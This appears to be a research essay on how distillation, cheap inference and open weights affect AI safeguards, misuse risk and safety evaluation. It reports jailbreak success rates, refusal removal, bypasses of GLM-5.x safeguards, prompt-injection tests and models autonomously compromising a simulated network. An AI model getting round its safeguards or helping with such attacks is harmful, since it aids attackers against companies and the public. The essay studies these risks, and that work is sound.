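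Distillation can also worsen some behaviors and improve others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from reasoning teachers with ordinary instruction-trained models. On harmless prompts, the distilled models produced toxic text slightly more often (20.3 percent versus 17.7 percent) and stereotypes about twice as often (10.5 percent versus 4.9 percent). However, they were better at protecting private information.

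The evidence that distilled models lose their teachers' safeguards is thinner than some researchers imply. Hartman and colleagues, who edit reasoning traces to hinder distillation, write that distilled models "often lose the safety alignment" of their teachers. They cite two papers, Jahan and Sun's and another that is mainly about using distillation to make small models safer.

### Distilling refusals on purpose

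That second paper, by Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), presents a method called *EASE*. The researchers gave the teacher 10,000 jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around a model's refusals, each with a written safety policy. The teacher reasoned about whether to help, then answered. The researchers discarded harmful answers and trained the student on the remaining answers and their reasoning. They left the policy out of the training data, so the student had to learn to reason this way without seeing it.

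In a second round, they added jailbreaks that had fooled the original student, along with ordinary tasks and plainly harmful requests that needed no deliberation. The table shows how often, in percent, jailbreaks from a test called WildJailbreak succeeded:

| Student | Before training | Trained on refusals without reasoning | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.8 | 23.3 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.7 | 18.5 | 5.4 |
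| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 12.7 | 3.4 |

Scores on three general tests fell by at most slightly more than one point. The teacher was itself a model DeepSeek had distilled from R1, so even a distilled model can teach safe behavior if someone selects the training data for safety. The second round also limited the extra computation. Students that reasoned about safety before every answer wrote an average of 298 extra tokens per question on a test of common sense.

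Adding safe examples can also backfire. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to protect student models from jailbreaks by training them on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini. The students became less safe and worse at reasoning. Jailbreaks worked on o1-mini only 3.1 percent of the time, but the paper suggests that distillation amplified these failures. It also suggests that safe answers on dangerous subjects can resemble harmful ones closely enough to weaken refusals. Shi and colleagues removed harmful answers and taught the reasoning behind each refusal, which may explain their greater success.

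*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that a larger or more capable teacher did not always produce a safer student. A 14B Qwen model lost 48 to 57 percent of its general usefulness when it learned safety reasoning from a very weak teacher, the 1.5B model distilled from R1.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Removing harmful text from the training data may not remove every bad influence. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from unrelated data. In one example, they instructed a teacher to love cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They kept only the outputs that contained nothing but numbers and fine-tuned a student on them. The student then named cats unusually often when asked for its favorite animal.

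Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model. One explanation is that raising the probability of one token in a model also raises the probability of certain unrelated tokens. Those links presumably differ between base models, so training a different model on the same numbers would not make it favor cats.

The effect also appears to be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on sets of 10,000 number sequences. In the wolf version, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4 percent of its answers when Qwen's standard opening instruction was present in both training and testing, compared with 8.9 percent before training. Without that instruction in the test, the figure fell to 12.9 percent. With an instruction that named ChatGPT in both training and testing, it reached 97.9 percent.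 Transfer was weaker when LoRA added too few or too many parameters, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters. Llama 3.1 did not show the effect. OpenAI's models showed it reliably, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the open-weight results may not explain those cases.

Claude and Qwen have different base models, so a Qwen student should not pick up Claude's caution or flaws in this way. The effect matters more when the teacher and student share a base model. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) examines this risk with teachers based on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B, and warns that a student can inherit a teacher's compromised safety from data with no harmful content.

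### What GLM-5.2 refuses

A released model can still refuse harmful requests. In July 2026, CAISI sent 30 requests for help with clearly malicious or unauthorized cyberattacks to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that trailed the frontier by about half a year overall. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed.

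The model did not refuse any of ten exploit-development tasks. In each, it worked as an agent for up to 300 turns to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. These tasks involve no stated malicious purpose, and defenders do similar work to find out how serious a flaw is. A model that refuses mainly in response to stated bad intent will therefore help both attackers and defenders.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI scored how fully the models complied, not whether their answers were correct, so the result does not show how useful the answers would be to an attacker.

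CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra filters, as someone who downloads it would, but tested the American models with all the safeguards the public encounters. This is a fair comparison of what people can get from each model, but it cannot separate the effects of training from those of filters.

The safety nonprofit SaferAI found even fewer refusals. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (work with both beneficial and harmful uses). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. CAISI's results suggest that GLM-5.2 may have complied because few of SaferAI's tasks stated a harmful purpose. Refusals also barely hindered AISI's hacking tests, where DeepSeek V4 Pro refused tasks occasionally but not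 consistently.

GLM-5.2 did better when CAISI tested whether malicious instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents could take control of an agent. None of 31 public attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and it withstood attacks tailored to each model better than other open-weight models did, though not as well as the American closed models. This protection is likely to last longer after release than refusals, because users benefit from it and have no reason to remove it.

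Anyone who holds the weights can remove trained refusals, so CAISI's figures show only how much protection a model has before anyone tries to remove it. GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, delayed the release of the model's weights by two weeks in August to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the finding is consistent with a December comparison of how models behave as agents, in which open-weight models also did worst, according to Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026).

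Keeping a model closed does not guarantee strong safeguards. The research group FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while an attacker could reliably get this help from either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. But the developer of a closed model can fix such a weakness for every user at once, which is impossible once people have their own copies of the weights.

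### Whether distilled models keep their teachers' safeguards

In February, Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards" that American companies build, so dangerous abilities could spread "with many protections stripped out entirely". It published no safety tests of such models. The claim is clearly right about filters, monitoring and bans. For refusals, the experiments with small models support a narrower claim, that distillation on ordinary data does not reliably pass refusals on and can weaken those the student model already has.

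Distilled models can lose safeguards whether or not the distillation is illicit. The student models in Budathoki and colleagues' study lost refusals even though their teachers were open-weight models. Developers can also train new safeguards into a distilled model, and they choose what it should avoid. For example, Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write alternatives to politically sensitive queries, probably to train its own models to steer away from censored topics. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, says Chinese rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse. Weak refusals on hacking and biology may therefore partly reflect what developers and regulators consider important.

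GLM-5.2 could help show how distillation affects safeguards, but it is unclear how Z.ai trained it. The US agencies named Z.ai among the companies they accuse of distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8". The claim is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond. If the researchers are right, GLM-5.2 shows that a distilled model can still refuse most openly malicious requests while falling well short of its teachers on others; if not, its weak safeguards have some other cause.

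### Removing dangerous material before training

A model that has learned dangerous material can reveal it once someone removes its refusals. Developers can try to prevent this by filtering the material out of the training data before pretraining. This safeguard comes with every copy of the weights, and users can't simply switch it off, because the model never learned the material.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. But they could still use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool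 might. Filtering therefore protects less against a user who already has the right documents than against one who does not know what to look for.

Filters also make mistakes, and training sets are so large that even small error rates matter. DeepSeek-V4's pretraining used about 32 trillion tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 is dangerous and a filter catches 99 percent of those. About 32 million dangerous tokens still get through, the equivalent of some 240 books of 100,000 words. If the filter also wrongly removes 1 percent of the harmless text, the model loses about 320 billion tokens, including some of the biology that doctors and researchers need. (The error rates and the share of dangerous text are invented.)

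Filtering works better against the misuse of pathogens than against hacking, because detailed knowledge about a few pathogens is a fairly distinct subject that a model can do without. Hacking draws on the same understanding of software as ordinary programming, so a developer could not remove all of that understanding without making the model worse at programming, its most popular use. Filtering would therefore do little to stop a model from carrying out the exploit-development tasks that GLM-5.2 never refused.

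Distillation can undo the benefit of filtering a model's training data. A teacher model cannot pass on facts it never learned, but a student model gets most of its facts from its own pretraining. If a developer distills a filtered teacher into a base model that someone else trained on unfiltered text, the student may combine the teacher's reasoning with the knowledge the teacher's developer left out.

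## How wider access changes the risk of misuse

Cheaper models with weaker safeguards help people who want to do harm as well as everyone else. The added harm depends on what was holding those people back. A lower price does little for someone who lacks a laboratory, but it greatly helps someone who wants to try the same computer break-in on thousands of companies.

### From a lower price to more harm

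When inference prices fall, more people can afford to attempt misuse. This matters mainly for tasks that use millions of tokens, such as running an agent against a company's network for hours.

A lower price also lets each person try more often. Suppose an attack has a 1 percent chance of working on any one target and the attacker has $1,000. At $100 per attempt, the attacker can afford ten attempts and has about a 10 percent chance of at least one success. At $10 per attempt, the same money buys 100 attempts and a 63 percent chance. Attackers benefit from repeated attempts because they can usually tell reliably whether they got in.

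When capable open-weight models are cheap to run, people with something to hide have little reason to stay with a provider that monitors its customers, so fewer attempts at misuse take place where anyone can see them. Providers also have more requests to check as use grows.

Defenders can buy the same models as attackers. A company can have an agent search its own software for flaws and fix them before an attacker finds them. The net effect depends on which side adopts cheap models faster.

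### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people and organizations can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance over time, so those who could already afford the best performance can get even better performance.

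Their model deals with the falling cost of training. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Falling inference prices have the same two effects on people who run models but don't train them.

A small example shows how the effects combine. Suppose a model's performance is the base-10 logarithm of the money spent on training, multiplied by an efficiency that starts at 1 and rises tenfold each year. Some dangerous ability appears at a performance of 9. (All these numbers are invented.)

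| Year | Spends $100 million | Spends $1 million | Spends $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| 5 | 13 | 11 | 9 |

The large developer reaches the dangerous ability after one year, the smaller company after three and the individual after five. By then the large developer is at 13. Pilz and colleagues conclude from this pattern that dangerous abilities will usually appear first at a few well-funded developers, which gives society some time to prepare. They also conclude that when everyone else gains the ability, those developers will still have stronger models that they could use for defense.

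The second conclusion fails if extra performance stops being useful above some level. If performance above 11 brought no benefit in the example, the smaller company would catch up in year 5 and the individual in year 7. A lead also helps little in fields where attackers have the advantage. Pilz and colleagues give biotechnology as a likely case, since even a very good model may not find a cure for a biological agent that a weaker model helped to design.

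The basic model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant and that people can use only the AI models they train. In practice, the largest developers have increased their spending faster than others, which widens their lead. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can use it immediately, without waiting for training costs to fall.

The performance effect was large in hacking in 2026. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14, 15 and 17 percent. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, so the test can still measure further improvement.

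### When price matters and when it does not

The expected harm from one kind of misuse in a year is a product of four numbers:

expected harm = people who try × attempts each × chance of success per attempt × damage per success

Price affects the number of attempts, but only up to a point:

attempts each = the smaller of (budget / cost of an attempt) and (attempts that time, targets or materials allow)

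Suppose 1,000 criminals try to extort money from companies online. Each has $500 and time for at most 20 attempts, and an attempt costs $100 in model use. One attempt in 100 succeeds and does $20,000 of damage. Each criminal can afford five attempts, so the expected harm is 1,000 × 5 × 0.01 × $20,000, or $1 million. If the price falls tenfold, each can afford 50 attempts but has time for only 20, so the expected harm rises to $4 million and would not rise further if the price fell again.

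Suppose ten people want to carry out a biological attack and each has $60,000. An attempt takes $50,000 of equipment and materials and $100 of model use, has a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding, and does $1 billion of damage if it succeeds. Each person can afford one attempt, so the expected harm is 10 × 0.00001 × $1 billion, or $100,000. A tenfold fall in the model's price cuts the cost of an attempt from $50,100 to $50,010. Each person can still afford only one, so the expected harm stays the same.

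The table shows what happens to the expected harm in these invented cases when one thing changes at a time:

| Case | At the start | Model price falls tenfold | Chance of success doubles | A provider blocks 90% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online extortion | $1 million | $4 million | $2 million | $100,000 |
| Biological attack | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $10,000 |

When materials limit misuse, a lower model price adds almost nothing to the risk, though greater capability can increase it. Monitoring matters in both cases. If the extortionists move from a provider that blocks 90 percent of their attempts to an open-weight model with no blocking, the harm rises tenfold, a larger increase than the price cut could cause. Better defense can offset a price cut. If the chance of success fell to 0.25 percent after the model became cheaper, the harm from extortion would return to $1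 million.

Lower prices can also lead more people to attempt attacks, because cheap attacks can be profitable against targets that were once too small. If one in 100 attacks on small businesses succeeds and brings in $5,000, the average return is $50 per attempt, so attackers lose money when each attempt costs $100 and make money when it costs $10. However, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, that AI is unlikely to change hostile groups' goals fundamentally, though it is highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

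Calculating expected harm is much less useful for catastrophes. Nobody knows whether the chance of a successful biological attack is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000, and the expected harm is a hundred times greater at the higher probability.

### Cheap models and familiar weaknesses

Hacking is the clearest example of how falling prices lead to harm. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). The attackers were using software that lets AI agents carry out attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The software's developers had built it for security professionals, who test their clients' defenses by attacking them. Attackers reportedly used one such program against the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals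 and state-sponsored groups use it.

The NCSC says attacks have become cheaper largely because this software is widely available and works with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to developers' paid APIs without permission, so the finding covers API access as well as open weights. A provider's bans are less effective when people can reach its models through someone else's account.

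The NCSC also says that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploit are new, and that the tools the agents use give a typical attacker no new capability. But attackers can now get more done, because the agents work faster and search more thoroughly than people working without them, learn from failures at once, and cost little to run in large numbers. A forgotten password or an unprotected interface that might have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. In the expected-harm sum, the number of attempts has multiplied, while the chance of success per attempt may have barely changed.

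The NCSC thinks ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly all the misuse it has seen. The agents are also noisy, so defenders who are watching can detect them easily, though the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier.

This is evidence that cheap models contribute to real attacks, but it doesn't measure how much. The NCSC did not publish a count, and other things changed besides the price of models. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record rate at which software makers were issuing fixes. Prices had been falling for years by then, so a sudden rise in the autumn seems more likely to have come from the attack software spreading, or from cheap models becoming good enough to run it, than from a steady decline in price. The effects of capability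 and price are hard to separate, since a capable model is of little use to most attackers until it is also cheap.

### Why defenders benefit more slowly

Defenders can buy the same models as attackers at the same prices, and some pay less. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* describes a six-month, $1 billion program that offers subsidized models, training and support to organizations that could not otherwise afford them. The program starts in the United States and covers water utilities, community banks, electric grid operators, local governments and the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

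But defenders find it harder to let AI act by itself. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that this gives attackers an advantage. Automated tools do well when there is a clear signal of success, which attacks provide and defense often doesn't. Defenders also lose more from mistakes. A bad fix on a live system can shut down the business it was supposed to protect, while a failed attack usually wastes only the attacker's effort. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which is slow.

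Chismon's argument is about verification, which also determines how much repeated attempts help a model. It applies less to finding and fixing software flaws before release, when a developer can run tests and discard a bad fix without hurting anyone. It applies most to organizations with old systems they must keep running. Chismon recommends that they start with low-risk uses, such as summarizing threat reports with AI, and says that safe autonomous defense is still unsolved.

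### What the best closed models can do

The attacks that the NCSC describes rely on weaknesses that competent defenders would have fixed. A test by the AI Security Institute (AISI) shows that the most capable models can go further. AISI spent five months building and securing a simulated company network called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the new network has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberate way in.

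Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. AISI had expected the test to last much longer.

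Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. Real defenders might have noticed an intruder during the 15 hours of a typical run. But if all three models had this head start, it does not explain why both new models always succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

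Money is hardly a barrier to an attack like this any more. Someone with $168 still can't buy one from OpenAI, because the public version of the model has safeguards, and no open-weight model has passed the test. At present, the main thing keeping this ability from many people is that they don't have permission to use the model without safeguards. The cost also fell quickly once a model had the ability. The newer model's median run cost about 60 percent less than the older one's, although OpenAI cut the list price by only a fifth. Most of the saving came from the newer model finishing the job with less work.

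Open-weight models have matched earlier hacking results four to seven months after the closed model's release. At that pace, one would repeat this result between January and April 2027. That is a guess, because the past lag may not hold for a jump this large. In December 2026, before that period, the NCSC wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that frontier progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

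Price matters least for governments, which can pay for the best models or build their own. According to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), the NCSC told Britain in November to prepare for such an attack within that time and named China as probably the best equipped to carry one out. The performance effect is the main concern with an attacker like this. Cheap open-weight models matter more for criminals who could never have hired a team of hackers.

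### What novices can do in a biology laboratory

Biological misuse worries researchers because a single successful attack could kill many people. But an attack requires materials, equipment and hands-on skill, which a model cannot supply. Two controlled studies, both using models from 2025, measured how much a model helps a beginner.

The larger study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks they worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was one that scientists routinely use to carry genes into cells. All participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the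 filters that normally screen dangerous questions. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

The models made no measurable difference to the main result, whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). Participants with models did better at growing cells: 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

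The models were least useful where a task needed exact details. When participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models asked for supplies sooner than those without, but were no more likely to ask for the correct ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching.

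The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. The researchers chose its size expecting 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling the tasks, they estimate that a model makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might have had no effect or more than doubled the success rate, but a tenfold effect on such tasks is unlikely.

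The result is also fairly direct evidence about the role of price, because participants used the best models of the time for free. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks. Even if all were output tokens, they would cost $56 at the current price of Claude Fable 5.2. People who used the models more did not succeed more often at growing cells, so cheaper tokens would not have helped them.

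In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a far larger effect on work that can be done at a computer. They gave 57 novices difficult questions and design problems from eight tests related to biological risk, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who used models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert results, but that comparison favors the novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use models.

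The models alone often did better than novices using them. This may be because beginners reject right answers or fail to ask for the ones that matter. Most participants (89.6 percent) said safeguards gave them little trouble getting the information they needed.

Both studies used models of about the same age, so the difference between fourfold and 1.4-fold probably comes mainly from the tasks they tested. Models are much better at supplying knowledge than the practical skill to use it. Neither study covers every step of making a weapon. Hong and colleagues gave participants a working laboratory and a list of materials to choose from, whereas a real attacker would have to obtain a laboratory and materials without attracting attention. But their participants were novices, and a trained biologist who lacks one piece of knowledge might gain much more from a model.

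The models in these trials are now more than a year old, and downloadable models have since surpassed them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because newer tools make fewer of the errors that held their participants back. The trial is good evidence that wide access to the models of mid-2025 did not give beginners a virologist's skills, but much weaker evidence about what a beginner could do with the models of December 2026.

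### Fraud and influence

Fraud needs no laboratory and little technical skill, so cheap text might make more difference there. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which 101 people were sent emails containing a link. Ordinary scam emails got 12 percent of recipients to click. Emails that a model had researched and personalized by itself got 54 percent, the same as emails written by human experts. Each group had only about 25 people, so the uncertainty is roughly 20 percentage points either way, but the gap between the model's emails and ordinary scam emails is too large to be chance.

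The model wrote no better than an expert, so its advantage is that it saves labor. A personalized attack used to take someone's time for each victim, which limited such attacks to valuable targets. At the price of Claude Haiku 5.5, writing 20,000 tokens about each of 10,000 people would cost around $100. For this kind of attack, a lower price almost completely removes the limit on the number of attempts. But after a victim clicks, the criminal still has to get them to hand over money or a password and then move the money without getting caught, and banks can intervene at both stages.

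Political persuasion depends less on having the best model than on training a model to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people and 19 models. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, a larger gain than from personalizing the message or using a larger model. It made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as GPT-4o. Anyone who can fine-tune a downloaded model could therefore make it more persuasive without the developer knowing. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

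These participants had agreed to talk to a model about politics. Outside an experiment, the hard part is getting people's attention. OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) examined five campaigns that had used the company's models and rated none above 2 on a six-point scale of impact. The models had helped the campaigns produce more text, with fewer language errors, but few real people read it. This evidence dates from 2024 and covers only campaigns that OpenAI caught on its own service.

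### How much of the risk is new

People can find scams, hacking tools and biology textbooks without any AI model. Sceptics therefore argue for measuring marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what people could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed this argument for open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked researchers to compare such models with closed models and existing tools like search engines, and to account for existing defences. They found that most earlier misuse studies had not done so.

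Some of the newer evidence does make that comparison and partly supports the sceptics. In the laboratory trial, people with only the internet finished the central tasks as often as people with models. The attacks that the NCSC describes exploit old weaknesses, and well-known measures would stop nearly all of them. The human experts' scam emails worked as well as the model's.

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

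Attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the flaws recorded in each year, but because more flaws were recorded in 2026, the number exploited rose from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400. If attackers had been unable to keep up with the increase in new flaws, the share would have fallen by half. The constant share means that AI has not made the typical flaw more dangerous, but the total danger may still have grown.

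The broader sceptical case is that societies change slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on ability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. If they are right, a model that passes a test of hacking or biology may be a long way from causing harm in the world, where an attacker faces many problems that no test contains. The gap between the two biology studies fits this view well.

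It fits hacking less well. Breaking into a network has a checkable result, while protecting one is much closer to an open-ended task, as Chismon points out. The chasm that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe would then favor attackers. Slow organizational change would also favor them, because a small criminal group can adopt a new tool in a day, while a hospital may take months to replace an old system. Kapoor and his colleagues allow for this in their proposals, which call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. The NCSC's advice to fix familiar weaknesses is a form of resilience.

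The comparison with existing tools also becomes less reassuring when developers repeat it for every release. Each new open-weight model adds little to the ones people can already download, so its marginal risk can look small, but the baseline rises with each release. If ten models in a row each raised expected harm by 10 percent, the total would be about 2.6 times its starting level, and no single release would have looked like the cause.

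## What cheaper and copied models mean for safety evaluation

Developers and governments decide whether a model is safe enough to release largely by testing it. Each result applies to one version of the model, run in one way, with a limit on spending. As prices fall and copies multiply, people soon use the model in untested conditions. Developers who hide reasoning traces to prevent distillation also leave outside testers less to examine. But cheap inference also helps testers, because they can afford enough runs to find rare failures.

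### Scores that depend on the budget

How dangerous a model appears in a hacking test depends on how many tokens the tester lets it use. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, reported that models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the token limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't do those tasks.

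The limit has an even larger effect on estimates of how long a task a model can handle. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models could complete hacking tasks that take a person about 2 hours 80 percent of the time with 2.5 million tokens. With 50 million, they could do the same for tasks that take about 14 hours. An agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour and billions on a week's work, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

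The token budget also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. Among models released over the past year, AISI's trend in the length of hacking tasks models can complete was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI concludes that newer models gain more from extra computation. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* describes a slightly different pattern, in which the largest useful budget grows over time but the gain per token shows no consistent trend. Both can be true if newer models can use more tokens before they stop improving, without gaining more from each token.

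Larger budgets do little on some tests. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised the usual token limits on five public benchmarks and averaged the gains of six models:

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
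| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two programming tests rose little because their usual limits were already high. HealthBench scores also barely rose, even with a limit 625 times as high. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

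Repeated attempts also help more when the model gets feedback. In half of the runs, the researchers told the model whether each answer it submitted was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Hackers usually get such feedback, so the higher figure is the better guide to the risk of models being misused for hacking.

### What a price cut does to an old result

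When a model becomes cheaper to run, the same money buys more tokens. If its score rises by 8 points for each tenfold increase in tokens (an invented figure), the gain at constant spending is:

points gained = 8 × log₁₀(old price / new price)

A tenfold price cut therefore adds 8 points without any change to the model. OpenAI's 80 percent cut to GPT-5.6 Luna would add 5.6.

This formula uses the price of the tested model itself. Most of the fall in the price of a given ability comes from new models, each of which needs its own tests. If only cheaper hardware lowered an old model's price, by 30 percent a year, the price would fall 2.9-fold in three years, adding 3.7 points. The price can also rise, as DeepSeek's did in August. Still, anyone can keep running an open-weight model for years, so its testers need to allow for larger budgets than are normal on release day.

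The simplest remedy is to report how success changes with spending. METR notes that one score at a fixed budget is enough when performance levels off early, but not when it is still rising when the budget runs out. Gundlach and colleagues want evaluators to publish what each benchmark run costs. Publishing token counts too, split into input, cached input and output, would let readers recalculate the cost when prices change.

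A government institute can afford larger token budgets. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. At the average price, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost $3,500. On many public benchmarks, the budget for a task is far less than it would cost to pay a person to do it. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, by joelbkr, gives the example of WeirdML, where agents spend at most a few dollars on machine-learning problems that would take a person hours and cost hundreds of dollars.

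AISI and Irregular also suggest a way to choose the limit. On hard tasks, the cost per solved task is very high at small budgets because few runs succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong. An attacker who wants the most break-ins for the money would stop each run near the lowest point and start another, so a test with a smaller limit would miss the attacker's best strategy.

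### Which copy a result covers

A safety test covers the model tested, but many people use altered copies. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, counted about 2,700 models on Hugging Face derived from four small base models. They tested eight relatives of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on harmful requests, and these scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the original.

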